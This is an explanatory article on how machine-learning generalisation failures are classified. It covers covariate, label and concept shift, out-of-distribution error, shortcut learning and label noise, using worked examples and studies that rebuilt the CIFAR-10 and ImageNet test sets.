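# Distribution shift, out-of-distribution failure and shortcut learning: how failures of generalisation in machine learning are classified

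## What does it mean for a model to generalise?

In machine learning, generalisation is a model's ability to give correct answers on examples that were not used to train it. Developers fit a model to examples whose answers they know, then use it on examples whose answers they don't. When the model is less accurate in use than it was in training, the most common names for the problem are in-distribution degradation, domain shift, out-of-distribution error and shortcut learning. Some of these terms describe the data, some describe what the model has learned, and some describe the resulting error, so they are not all rival explanations. Telling them apart requires a few concepts from statistics.

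### Inputs, labels and their source

For a program that sorts photographs of animals into "cow" and "camel", each photograph is an input, written X, and the correct answer is its label, written Y. A feature is any property of the input that a model could use, such as the brightness of one pixel, the outline of a hump or the sand in the background. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the word just as broadly, for raw pixels and for attributes such as the colour of a bird's wing. The model is a function, f, that takes a photograph and returns a label.

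The photographs come from particular farms, deserts and cameras, and particular people labelled them. Statisticians represent this source by a joint distribution, P(X,Y), which assigns a probability to every combination of photograph X and label Y. A cow on grass might be common, a cow on a beach rare, and a camel labelled "cow" rarer still. Nobody can write this distribution down for photographs, so developers know it only through samples.

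The joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

In the first product, P(X) is how often each photograph appears and P(Y|X) is how likely each label is, given the photograph. In the second, P(Y) is how common cows and camels are and P(X|Y) is what photographs of each animal look like. Most of the named types of distribution shift, such as covariate shift and label shift, are changes in one factor while the other factor in that product stays fixed.

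The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that can occur under it, roughly those with a probability above zero. If every training photograph shows an animal by day, photographs taken at night lie outside the support of the training distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof that training data alone cannot guarantee correct labels outside the support. Let A be a set of photographs that never occur in training but do occur in use. Suppose two labelling rules agree everywhere except on A, where they give opposite answers. Both rules produce the same training data, so a learning procedure that has only those data must return the same model in both cases, and on A that model is wrong under at least one of the rules. The proof assumes that the labels on A could be anything. In practice, a cow photographed at night is still a cow, and a model trained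 on daylight photographs may recognise it.

A domain is, loosely, one source of data. The survey *Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a joint distribution P(X,Y), while another survey, *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021), defines it as the data sampled from such a distribution. The difference matters little. How finely to divide data into domains is a practical choice. Photographs and sketches can count as two domains, and so can data from two hospitals or two cameras. In speech recognition, researchers sometimes treat every speaker as a domain, so one standard collection of about 65,000 recordings has 1,888 domains.

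### Training by minimising average error

Most learning theory assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Independent" means that drawing one example does not change the chances of drawing any other, and "identically distributed" means that every example comes from the same joint distribution. In a collection of cow photographs, twenty frames from one video would break the first condition, and a batch added late from a new farm would break the second. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual way of meeting the assumption, which is to split one collection at random into a training set and a test set. Random splitting makes the two sets resemble each other, but it does not make either resemble the data the model will be used on. Data from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID),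 and data from any other distribution are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

A loss function puts a number on each mistake. The simplest charges 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk of a model is its expected loss over a whole distribution, so with this simple loss the risk is just the error rate over everything the source could produce. Developers cannot compute the risk, because they do not have the distribution. They can compute the average loss on the training examples, the empirical risk, and most training procedures search a family of functions for one that makes this average small. That is empirical risk minimisation, one of the two principles of learning that Vapnik (1991), in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, set out. (The other, structural risk minimisation, also takes account of how complex the family of functions is.)

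This procedure does not specify how the model should arrive at its answers. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that a classifier is trained on images and labels, without an explanation of what makes an animal the kind it is. If grass predicts "cow" as well as horns do, minimising the average loss does not favour using horns over grass.

A useful model needs a low training error, or empirical risk, that carries over to new examples. A lookup table that stores every training photograph with its label has a training error of zero but has no basis for labelling a new one. A program that outputs "cow" for every photograph performs the same on old and new examples, but it is wrong half the time if half the photographs show cows and half show camels.

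### The error in use as a sum

Let S be the training sample, P the distribution it came from, and Q the distribution of the examples that the model receives in use. Write R(S) for the training error and R(P) and R(Q) for the risks under the two distributions. Then

R(Q) = R(S) + (R(P) − R(S)) + (R(Q) − R(P))

or, in words, the error in use equals the training error plus the generalisation gap plus the shift gap. The equation holds for any model and any data, because the extra terms cancel. Zhao writes the later part of it, R(Q) as R(P) plus a "price of changing distributions", and observes that classical learning theory concerns the difference between R(S) and R(P) and is silent about that price.

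Suppose the cow-and-camel classifier mislabels 2% of its training photographs, 8% of fresh photographs from the same source, and 25% of the photographs that a customer sends in. (The numbers are invented.)

| Part of the error | How to get it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | Error on the training photographs | 2 points |
| Generalisation gap | 8% − 2% | 6 points |
| Shift gap | 25% − 8% | 17 points |
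| Error in use | Sum of the parts | 25 points |

A developer who sees only the first and last figures knows that performance fell by 23 points, but not where the loss occurred. If she also has the middle figure, 8%, she knows that about three quarters of the loss appeared when the source of the photographs changed. Even if the model performed perfectly on new photographs from the old source, a shift gap would remain.

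The accuracy of these figures depends on the samples used to measure them. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, who built new test sets for two well-known image collections in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), calculate that with 10,000 test images the 95% confidence interval for accuracy extends at most about one point either way. There are often far fewer labelled examples from the place where the model is used. If the customer supplies 100 labelled photographs and the model gets 25 wrong, the same method gives an interval from about 17% to 35%, so the shift gap could be anywhere from 9 to 27 points. The 8% can also be systematically too low if developers tuned the model's settings against the test set, an effect that Recht and colleagues call the adaptivity gap. If the true figure were 10%, two of the 17 points would belong to the generalisation gap.

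Either gap can be negative. A customer whose photographs are all sharp close-ups may see fewer errors than the developer did. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2021) divides the error on new domains into four parts and notes that some can also be negative when the new domains are easier to classify than the old ones. A shift gap near zero therefore does not prove that nothing changed, since the effects of a harder mix of animals and a better camera could cancel out.

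Authors use "generalisation gap" to mean different things. *Learning under Distribution Mismatch and Model Misspecification* (2021) uses it for the whole difference between training error and risk in use, which would be 23 points in the example. Recht and colleagues use it for the random sampling error of their new test sets, and their "distribution gap" corresponds to the shift gap with the sign reversed.

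### What the sum leaves out

The sum shows where accuracy is lost, but not why. Two more invented models, both with errors of 2%, 8% and 25%, show how much the sum leaves out.

One of the two models has learned nothing about animals and outputs "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand. In the source of its training photographs, 8% of photographs show an animal on the unusual ground (a cow on sand or a camel on grass), so the model errs on 8% of new photographs from that source. It errs on only 2% of the training photographs because it has memorised three quarters of the exceptions. In the customer's region, a quarter of the animals stand on the unusual ground, and the error rises to 25%. The other model classifies by the animal's shape. It has overfitted slightly, and the smeared lens on the customer's camera causes further errors.

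The grass-and-sand model is an exaggerated version of a real failure. Geirhos and colleagues describe classifiers that do well on cows in pasture and fail on cows at the beach, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* reports that very large models may memorise the training examples in which the convenient cue is missing. No calculation from the three error rates could distinguish the grass-and-sand model from the shape model. Neither could a test on fresh data from the old source, since both models score 92% on it.

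Zhou and colleagues recount an experiment by Torralba and Efros in which a classifier for pictures of people reached 99.6% accuracy on the collection it was trained on and 11.8% on a different one. Almost all of the loss, about 88 points, is shift gap. We cannot tell from the two percentages whether the scenes, the camera angles or the labelling had changed, or which features the classifier had been using.

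An average error rate also doesn't show how errors are spread across different kinds of input. An error rate of 25% in use might mean 25% on every kind of photograph, or 15% on four fifths of the photographs and 65% on the rest.

### Data, learned rule and outcome

Describing how a model generalises involves three separate questions. The first is how the distribution of the data in use differs from that of the training data, if it differs at all. The second is which features the model's learned rule depends on, and the third is what the error rates are. Geirhos and colleagues make much the same division when they trace where shortcuts come from. In their account, a dataset offers opportunities for shortcuts, training combines features into a decision rule, and the two together determine how the model generalises. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes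 the data from the rule especially clearly. A spurious correlation, such as the link between grass and cows, is in the data whether or not anyone trains a model, while a shortcut exists only once a model relies on that correlation.

Zhao lists three reasons why a model with a tiny error on its source data can fail elsewhere: the new inputs lie in a region that the training data did not cover, the labels follow a different rule, or the model relies on a shortcut that worked only on the source data. The first two reasons concern the data, while the third concerns the model and does harm only when the data also change. One failure can therefore have two of these causes at once, so a developer who finds one should still check for the others.

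The four everyday labels divide along the same lines. *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares them using a small image-classification experiment for each. Three use classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, and the fourth uses handwritten digits.

| Label | What it describes | What it leaves open | Experiment by Deng and colleagues |
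|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution degradation | Outcome: more error on fresh ID data than on the training data | Which rule the model learned | Train and test on CIFAR-10 classes where accuracy falls by more than 10% |
| Domain shift | Data: a change of source | Whether accuracy falls, and which rule the model learned | Test on CIFAR-10 images with added snow, blur or altered contrast; accuracy falls by about 25% to 70% |
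| OOD error | Data and outcome: error on examples from another distribution | What changed, and which rule the model learned | Test on STL-10, a different photograph collection; accuracy falls by less than 20% |
| Shortcut learning | Learned rule: reliance on a spurious correlation | Whether the data have changed, and so whether the error has risen yet | Train on digits whose colour goes with the label; test on digits where it does not |

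The rows overlap. STL-10 is a different source of photographs, so that experiment is as much a domain shift as the one with snow and blur. The recoloured digits come from a different distribution than the training digits, so the shortcut experiment is also an OOD test. Under the broad definition of OOD, every row but the first involves OOD data. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with systems that learn by trial and reward, accepts the broad definition but notes that the OOD label records a mismatch between training and use without identifying what changed.

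A model won't necessarily fail on data that is labelled out of distribution. In the STL-10 experiment, Deng and colleagues also measured how much the model's reliance on its internal features had changed from training, and found that the change was close to what they saw on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. The STL-10 photographs were out of distribution by any definition based on the source of the data, yet the model handled them in much the same way as familiar ones.

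## How can a model fail when the data have not changed?

In-distribution degradation can happen without any change in the data, and its size can vary a lot between classes in the same dataset. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Deng and colleagues, accuracy fell by more than 10 points between training and test images for some classes and by less than 3 for others. Common causes are overfitting, too few examples, wrong labels and classes that are hard to tell apart.

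### Overfitting and small samples

A model overfits when it learns coincidences in its training sample along with real patterns. Suppose every camel in a small training set happens to stand under a cloudy sky, although camels in the source as a whole stand under clouds no more often than cows do. A rule based on clouds will have a low training error but do no better than guessing on new photographs from the same source. The link between cows and grass, however, is real in that source, so a rule based on grass keeps working until the source changes.

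A useless rule is more likely to fit the training data by coincidence when the sample is small. If 1,000 such rules each label photographs as cows or camels by coin toss, the chance that at least one gets every training photograph right is 62% with ten photographs and about 0.1% with twenty.

A textbook bound makes the point general. Take m rules, fixed before anyone looks at the data, and n independent training examples. With a probability of at least 95%, the training error of every rule lies within

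√( ln(40m) / 2n )

of its risk. For 1,000 rules, that is 23 percentage points with 100 examples and 2.3 points with 10,000. For a large neural network, m is so huge that the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing, though such networks often do well on fresh data anyway.

### Wrong labels

Suppose annotators mislabel 5% of the animal photographs at random in both the training and test sets. A model that recognises every animal will score 95% on both, so it has no generalisation gap. A model that has also memorised the wrong training labels will score 100% in training but still no more than about 95% on the test set, and this gap comes from memorising the noise. Some noise can't be fitted even by memorising. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports duplicate images with different labels in ImageNet, a collection of over a million web photographs in 1,000 classes.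 A classifier that gives one answer per image must get at least one of the copies wrong.

Consistent mistakes are harder to notice. If annotators always confuse the same two snakes, a model that learns their mistake loses nothing on a test set that they also labelled. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel et al., 2026), seven trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which most researchers use as its test set. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. One "Saharan horned viper" was a sidewinder, which the team confirmed by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. When the team rescored models with the new labels, general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 gained 5 to 6 points, but models trained on ImageNet's labels gained at most 1.2. A plausible reason is that the ImageNet-trained models had learned the original annotators'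 habits, including their mistakes, although the team did not check the training labels.

Wrong labels also make images look harder to classify than they are. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 ImageNet-trained classifiers on the same validation set and found 1,892 images that all of them got wrong. Of the images for which the relabelling gave a clear result, 61% had a wrong label. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object in which no classifier named anything present.

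### A good average can hide a bad class

Here are some invented results for a classifier of farm animals, with the same mix of animals in training and testing.

| Class | Test photographs | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 500 | 99% | 98% | 1 point |
| Horse | 300 | 99% | 97% | 2 points |
| Sheep | 160 | 98% | 95% | 3 points |
| Camel | 40 | 95% | 40% | 55 points |
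| All | 1,000 | 98.7% | 94.9% | 3.8 points |

The model misses most camels, even though the results in the bottom row look good. Camels make up 4% of the photographs but account for 24 of the 51 errors. This failure does not involve distribution shift. A customer with a larger share of camel photographs would see a higher error rate, because the mix of classes would then have changed too.

The training data may have included too few camels for the model to learn to recognise them. In other cases the classes overlap. ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook computer", which Volkov and colleagues treat as equivalent, and more photographs would not help a model tell them apart.

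Estimating accuracy on each class takes more test data than estimating average accuracy with the same precision. If a model classifies 16 of 40 camels correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on camels runs from about 25% to 57%.

### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2018, researchers had competed on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost a decade, repeatedly using the same test images to choose between models. Some of the apparent progress might have been overfitting to those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) checked this in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* by collecting a new CIFAR-10 test set, and found that accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points. In 2019 they published a larger study that also covered ImageNet.

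Recht and colleagues closely followed the original data-collection procedures. CIFAR-10's images came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small web images filed by keyword. Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its keyword and collected new images in the same proportions. The proportions mattered because the most common keyword in the "airplane" class was "stealth bomber". One author took the role of the student labellers, and another took the role of the researchers who had checked the students' work. They removed near-copies of old images and ran no classifiers on the new images until they had finished collecting them. The final set had 2,000 images.

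For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr, the original source, during a similar period. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk looked at grids of 48 candidates and picked those that showed a given class. The share of workers who pick an image is its selection frequency. At least ten workers judged each image, and the grids included some of the old ImageNet images, so the team could estimate selection frequencies for both. They then chose ten new images per class with the same spread of selection frequencies as the old ones, which gave a test set of 10,000 images called ImageNet-V2.

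Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

| Test set | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Rank, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 → 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-15 | 93.0% | 84.9% | 27 → 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 → 31 |
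| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 → 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 → 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 → 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 → 64 |

Recht and colleagues considered several explanations for the drop in accuracy. Sampling error could account for only about one percentage point. About 8% of the original CIFAR-10 test images were near-copies of other images in the dataset, and most models classified almost all of these correctly. Excluding them lowers the score of a model with 93% overall accuracy to 92.4%, which explains 0.6 points of its drop of about 8. Retuning one model's settings for the new test set raised its accuracy only from 85.3% to 85.8%.

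Overfitting to the old test images also seemed unlikely. The models with the highest original scores tended to lose slightly less accuracy, whereas overfitting should have made newer models lose the most, since they came after more years of tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder, despite their care. To show how much this could matter, they built two more ImageNet test sets from the same Flickr candidates. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original on the matched set, 3.2 points below it on images that at least 70% of workers had picked, and 2.1 points above it on the images that workers had picked most often.

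### A bias in the matching

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a reason the matched images were harder. Ten workers give only a noisy estimate of how often workers in general would pick an image, and the noise does not cancel out when researchers use these estimates to match two collections of different quality.

As an invented example, suppose workers pick easy images 90% of the time and hard ones 50% of the time. Suppose also that 90% of the Flickr candidates are hard, but only 20% of the ImageNet images are, because earlier workers had already filtered them. An image that eight out of ten workers picked could be a hard one that was picked more often than usual by luck. The probability of this is 67% if the image comes from Flickr and 5% if it comes from ImageNet. The measured selection frequency is 80% in both cases, but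 the expected true frequency is about 63% for the Flickr image and 88% for the ImageNet image.

Engstrom and colleagues derived the size of the effect in a simplified model. If n workers judge each image, the selection frequencies in the new set follow a mixture:

new set = n/(n+α+β) · ImageNet + (α+β)/(n+α+β) · Flickr

Here α and β describe the spread of selection frequencies among the Flickr candidates. If both equal 2, then with ten workers per image, 29% of the new set has the profile of unfiltered Flickr images. Forty workers per image would reduce this share to 9%, but no finite number would reduce it to zero.

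They then had 40 new workers judge each image, with old and new images mixed in the same grids. The original study had estimated the average selection frequency at 71% for the old images and 73% for the new ones. The new measurements were 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, so people found the new images harder to recognise as members of their class. Reweighting ImageNet-V2 to match the old images on these measurements cut the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Estimates from 40 workers are still somewhat noisy, and accounting for that noise with a statistical model reduced the drop to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

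The effect also appears in the original data, so it does not depend on the new workers. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of the original judgments per image instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 points to 14, as their explanation predicts.

The correction attributes about 8 of the 11.7 points of the ImageNet drop to the bias, which made the new images harder and is therefore a distribution shift rather than in-distribution degradation. The other 3.6 points could come from further differences between the images or from overfitting to the old test set, and Engstrom and colleagues could not separate the two. Their correction also weakened the earlier argument against overfitting, because stronger models no longer clearly lost less accuracy than weaker ones. They did not re-analyse CIFAR-10.

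### Later checks of ImageNet-V2

Many photographs show several objects, but standard scoring accepts only one answer. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) compared 315 models on the original ImageNet test set and the newer ImageNet-V2. By their count, about 48% of the ImageNet-V2 images had more than one valid label, compared with 16% of the originals. With standard scoring, the models' accuracy was roughly 6 to 14 percentage points lower on ImageNet-V2. When any valid label counted as correct, the drop was between 0 and 11 points, and for 78 models it was less than one point.

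Anzaku and colleagues conclude that single-label scoring is largely responsible for the drop in accuracy. I put less weight on this because different teams labelled the two test sets. Volkov and colleagues later found several labels on 33% of the original images, twice the share in the labels that Anzaku and colleagues used. If the annotators of ImageNet-V2 were more thorough, the looser multi-label scoring would have helped models more on the new images, and the drop would have shrunk for that reason alone.

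Wrong labels look like a weaker explanation. Guo puts the share of wrong labels at 11.9% in ImageNet-V2 and at 11.1% or 15.7% in the original ImageNet, depending on whose relabelling is used. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 new images have wrong labels, but their baseline is ImageNet with corrected labels, so this doesn't show that the new set has more wrong labels than the original did. The drop in accuracy persists in newer models. 36 classifiers that Guo tested averaged 79% on the old images and 72% on the new ones.

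### Measurements that separate a small shift from ordinary degradation

A developer who has only an old score and a new one can't tell a slight change in how people selected the images from overfitting to the test set. The most direct way to tell them apart is to split the original collection at random and hide one part from everyone who trains or tunes models. If a model scores 92% on the familiar test set, 91% on the hidden part and 80% on a new collection, overfitting to the test set accounts for one percentage point of the drop and the shift accounts for 11, sampling error aside. Recht and colleagues knew of no such hidden set for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

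Without a hidden set, developers can look for differences between the old and new images. The same annotators should judge both, under the same instructions and without knowing which are which. If the developers used one round of judgments to select the new images, they need a second round to check how well the two sets match, because the first will make the match look better than it is. They can then rescore the models on images matched using the second round, to see how much of the drop is due to selection. Any remaining drop could come from overfitting or from a difference that nobody has measured.

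## What can change between training and use?

A classifier with a small generalisation gap can still fail when the joint distribution P(X,Y) changes between training and use. Such a distribution shift can range from a few more camels in the data to a new rule for labelling them. Older schemes classify shifts by which factor of the joint distribution changes, while newer schemes, built for real datasets, use where the data come from or which groups become more common.

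### Covariate, label and concept shift

The classical scheme names a shift after the factor of P(X) · P(Y|X) or P(Y) · P(X|Y) that moves.

| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each input appears | How likely each label is, given the input | The customer takes more photographs at dusk |
| Label shift | How common each class is | What each class looks like | The customer keeps more camels |
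| Concept shift | The relation between input and label | How often each input (or each class) appears, in strict definitions | Annotators label a photograph of both animals by the nearer one instead of the larger one |

"Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable. Covariate shift can make a classifier less accurate even when the correct label for every photograph stays the same. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of daylight photographs and 30% of those taken at dusk. If dusk photographs grow from 10% of the total to 50%, the overall error rate rises from 7.5% to 17.5%.

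Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term "covariate shift" in 2000. The wider subject got its name from *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), a book edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. In its opening chapter, Amos Storkey argues that if a model has the right P(Y|X) for every input, its predictions need not change when P(X) does. A change in P(X) becomes a problem when the model is too simple to be right everywhere. A straight line fitted to a curve, for instance, is a good approximation only where most of the training data lay.

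Three years later, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tried to standardise the terms in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. Of the definitions of covariate shift they collected, several kept P(Y|X) fixed, while one required it to change. They made their own definitions depend on whether the input determines the label or the label causes the input. In credit card fraud detection, the customer's behaviour (the input) determines whether there is fraud (the label). In medical diagnosis, the disease (the label) causes the symptoms (the input). Under their definitions, covariate shift occurs only in problems like fraud detection, and label shift only in problems like diagnosis. Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) fixed in problems like fraud detection, or a change in P(X|Y) with P(Y) fixed in problems like diagnosis. They did not name shifts in which both distributions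 change, which they considered rarer and, at the time, impossible to solve.

They also distinguished shifts from their causes, such as how the training data are selected. A bank sees repayment outcomes only for the loans it grants, so its training data leave out every applicant it rejected. Selection that depends only on the inputs can produce covariate shift, and selection that depends only on the label can produce label shift. If selection depends on both, any of the shifts can follow. If it depends on neither, it only makes the sample smaller.

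Researchers do not yet use the term "concept shift" consistently. Zhao uses it for any change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) also changes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) also uses it for the appearance of classes that were absent from training.

### A medical test before and after a shift

Suppose a clinic diagnoses a disease whenever a test comes back positive. The test is positive for 90% of ill people (its sensitivity) and negative for 80% of healthy people (its specificity). Here are the results for 1,000 people in three invented situations.

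| Situation | Ill, positive | Ill, negative (missed) | Healthy, positive (false alarm) | Healthy, negative | Error | Share of positives who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 10% are ill | 90 | 10 | 180 | 720 | 19% | 33% |
| Outbreak: 30% are ill | 270 | 30 | 140 | 560 | 17% | 66% |
| New strain: 10% are ill | 50 | 50 | 220 | 680 | 27% | 19% |

The outbreak is a label shift because the disease becomes more common while the test works as before. The clinic's rule misclassifies 10% of ill people and 20% of healthy people. Its overall error rate falls from 19% to 17% because a smaller share of people are now healthy.

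This improvement depends on counting all mistakes equally. The outbreak adds 20 missed cases and removes 40 false alarms, so if a missed case is more than twice as bad as a false alarm, the clinic is worse off.

The effect of the shift also depends on the model. In the original population only a third of the people with positive results are ill, so a developer who minimised the plain error rate on the original data would have ended up with a rule that calls everyone healthy. That rule's error rate triples from 10% to 30% in the outbreak, although the same shift helps another model.

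In the last row, the test misses a new strain half the time, and a harmless infection causes 40 extra false alarms. The share of positive results is still 27% and the share of ill people is still 10%, but the relation between them has changed. This is concept shift, even on the strict definitions. The error rate rises to 27%, but a clinic that monitored only the number of positive results would not detect the change.

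Some changes in P(Y|X) do no harm. In the outbreak, the probability of illness given a positive result rose from 33% to 66% while the error rate fell. Under Zhao's broad definition, the outbreak would count as concept shift as well as label shift.

### One observation, two explanations

Now suppose the clinic sees the share of positive results rise from 27% to 41% but does not yet know who is ill. If this is label shift, the test still has its old sensitivity and specificity, and the new prevalence p must satisfy

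0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.41

which gives p = 30% and an error rate of 17%. If it is covariate shift, a third of the people with positive results are still ill, as are 1.4% of those with negative results. The prevalence is then about 14.5% and the error rate is 28%. The clinic's rule has either improved slightly or become much worse, and the test results fit both stories equally well.

*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) treats this as a general limit. Under the paper's assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. Background knowledge can help. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) recommends models based on label shift when the class causes the features, as a disease causes a test result. New labels help more. If the clinic followed up 30 people with positive results, it would expect about 20 to be ill under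 label shift and 10 under covariate shift.

The same change can be both covariate shift and label shift. If every photograph clearly shows which animal is in it, a customer whose photographs include more camels changes P(X) and P(Y) but neither P(Y|X) nor P(X|Y). *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) avoids this overlap by requiring P(X|Y) to change in covariate shift.

### Unrecorded variables

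The name of a shift also depends on which variables the developers recorded. In Storkey's example of covariate shift, a model predicts lung cancer from smoking habits. After a smoking ban, people smoke less, but the risk for any given smoking habit stays the same.

Suppose that 10% of sixty-year-old smokers and 1% of sixty-year-old non-smokers develop the disease, and that the ban cuts the share of smokers at that age from 50% to 20%. For a model that uses age and smoking, this is covariate shift, because the share of smokers changes but the risks for smokers and non-smokers do not. For a model that uses only age, it is concept shift, because the risk at sixty falls from 5.5% to 2.8% while the distribution of ages stays the same. The same change in the population is therefore classified differently depending on whether the model uses smoking as an input.

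The general reason is a short formula. If T is the recorded part of the full input X, then

P(Y|T) = Σ P(Y|x) · P(x|T)

where the sum runs over all full inputs x. Under covariate shift P(Y|x) stays fixed, but the weights P(x|T) come from the input distribution and can change. Label shift does not have this problem. If the full inputs typical of each class stay the same, so does anything calculated from them. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) draws this contrast and warns against simplifying the set of inputs when the method relies on covariate shift.

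According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), changes in P(X) dominate in computer vision, because people agree about what an image shows. Changes in P(Y|X) are common in tabular data, which often leaves out variables that affect Y. For example, two people with the same age, job and schooling may earn different amounts in two states because of factors the table doesn't include.

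Ambiguous images can have the same problem. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, assume that each image comes from two kinds of hidden factors, core factors such as an animal's shape and non-core factors such as the ground. Only the core factors determine the label. In their model, the processes that produce images and labels stay the same, but the combinations of core and non-core factors change, which can change both P(X) and P(Y|X).

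Suppose 92% of animals on sand are camels in the training source, but only 75% are in the customer's region. The correct label for a sharp photograph is obvious in both places, but if a photograph is too blurred to show the animal's shape, the probability that it shows a camel falls from 92% to 75%. The same change in where animals stand is covariate shift for the sharp photographs and concept shift for the blurred ones. Shifts in which both factors change may therefore be more common than Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought.

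### New hospitals and new proportions

With real data, it is often easier to find out which hospital an image came from than which factor of the joint distribution has changed. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) built *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets, around this kind of information. Every example has a recorded domain d, with its own distribution P_d. The training data and the data in use are both mixtures of domains:

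P_train = Σ q_d · P_d  and  P_use = Σ r_d · P_d

where q_d and r_d are the shares of domain d. If the domains in use are all new, the model faces a domain shift, and Koh and colleagues usually measure its average accuracy. If the domains in use all appeared in training but their shares differ, it faces a subpopulation shift. They then usually measure accuracy on the worst domain, since no mixture of the domains can bring average accuracy below that.

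The boundary between the two is not sharp. A hospital that supplied one training image in 10,000 is technically not new. Some datasets combine both shifts. One contains satellite images from different years and regions, and its developers test models on later years and compare accuracy across regions. Koh and colleagues give an example in which accuracy is 55.3% for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa.

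The standard hospital example is Camelyon17. The input is a small square of lymph node tissue, 96 pixels on each side, and the label records whether the central part contains tumour. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) gives the sizes of the sets:

| Set | Squares of tissue | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 302,436 | 30 slides from three hospitals |
| ID test | 33,560 | The same 30 slides |
| OOD test | 85,054 | 10 slides from another hospital |

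The hospitals differ in their patients, their scanners, and how they prepare and stain tissue, according to *Causally Guided Gaussian Perturbations for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Medical Imaging* (2025). Half of the squares in every set contain tumour, so the design rules out label shift. A new stain changes what tumours look like, which changes P(X|Y). It is hard to tell whether P(Y|X) also changes, because the new stain might make some tissue more ambiguous.

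The shift gap combines the effect of new patients with the effect of a new hospital's laboratory, because the ID test squares come from the same slides as the training squares. A test on new slides from the old hospitals would separate the two effects. The OOD test set has 85,054 squares, but they come from only ten slides, so the result is less certain than it would be if the squares were independent.

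Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which accuracy fell substantially, so WILDS can't show how often real shifts do harm. They examined several others but left them out because performance hardly changed, including datasets for recognising objects seen from cars in different places and for judging the sentiment of Yelp reviews written by different users and at different times.

### Four types of subpopulation shift

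*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) divides subpopulation shift into four types based on classes and attributes. Attributes are properties, such as the background, that do not define the class.

- **Spurious correlation:** an attribute goes with a class in training but not in use, as grass goes with cows.
- **Attribute imbalance:** some attribute is rare in training, such as darkness in photographs of either animal.
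- **Class imbalance:** some class is rare in training, such as camels.
- **Attribute generalisation:** some attribute is absent from training, such as snow.

They derive the types from Bayes' theorem. If an input consists of core features c and an attribute a, then

P(y|c,a) = [P(c|y) / P(c)] · [P(a|y,c) / P(a|c)] · P(y)

The first bracket describes how strongly the core features point to the class, and is assumed to stay fixed. The second describes the influence of the attribute, and P(y) is how common the class is. For example, a photograph might show grass but be too blurred to show the animal. If cows and camels are equally common in its source, half of all animals stand on grass, and 92% of cows do, then the second bracket for "cow" is 0.92 / 0.5 = 1.84, which raises the probability of a cow from 50% to 92%.

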